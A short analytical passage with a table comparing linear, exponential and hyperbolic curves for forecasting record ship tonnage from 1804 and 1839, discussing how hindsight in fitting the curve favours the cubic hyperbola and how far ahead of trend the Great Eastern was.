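| Curve | 1839, forecast from 1804 | 1855, forecast from 1804 | 1855, forecast from 1839 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,741 | 2,838 | 3,229 |
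| Exponential | 2,814 | 2,955 | 3,284 |
| Simple hyperbola | 2,938 | 3,171 | 3,382 |
| Cubic hyperbola | 4,033 | no value | 4,187 |
| Actual tonnage | 3,104 | 3,853 | 3,853 |

The cubic hyperbola fits the whole series best and removes nearly all the jumps, but in 1804 it would have been the worst choice for forecasting. It would have overestimated the 1839 record by 30% and predicted infinitely large ships by about 1850, while the exponential curve would have underestimated the 1839 record by 9%. By 1839 the ranking had reversed, and the cubic hyperbola came closest to the 1855 record, with an error of 9% compared with 15% for the exponential.

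Even this test gives the cubic hyperbola an advantage, because AI Impacts chose its exponent after seeing the later ships. A forecaster in 1804 would have had to pick the exponent from the earlier records alone. The simple hyperbola, which would have given the best forecasts in 1804, puts the Great Eastern between 46 and 121 years ahead of its time.
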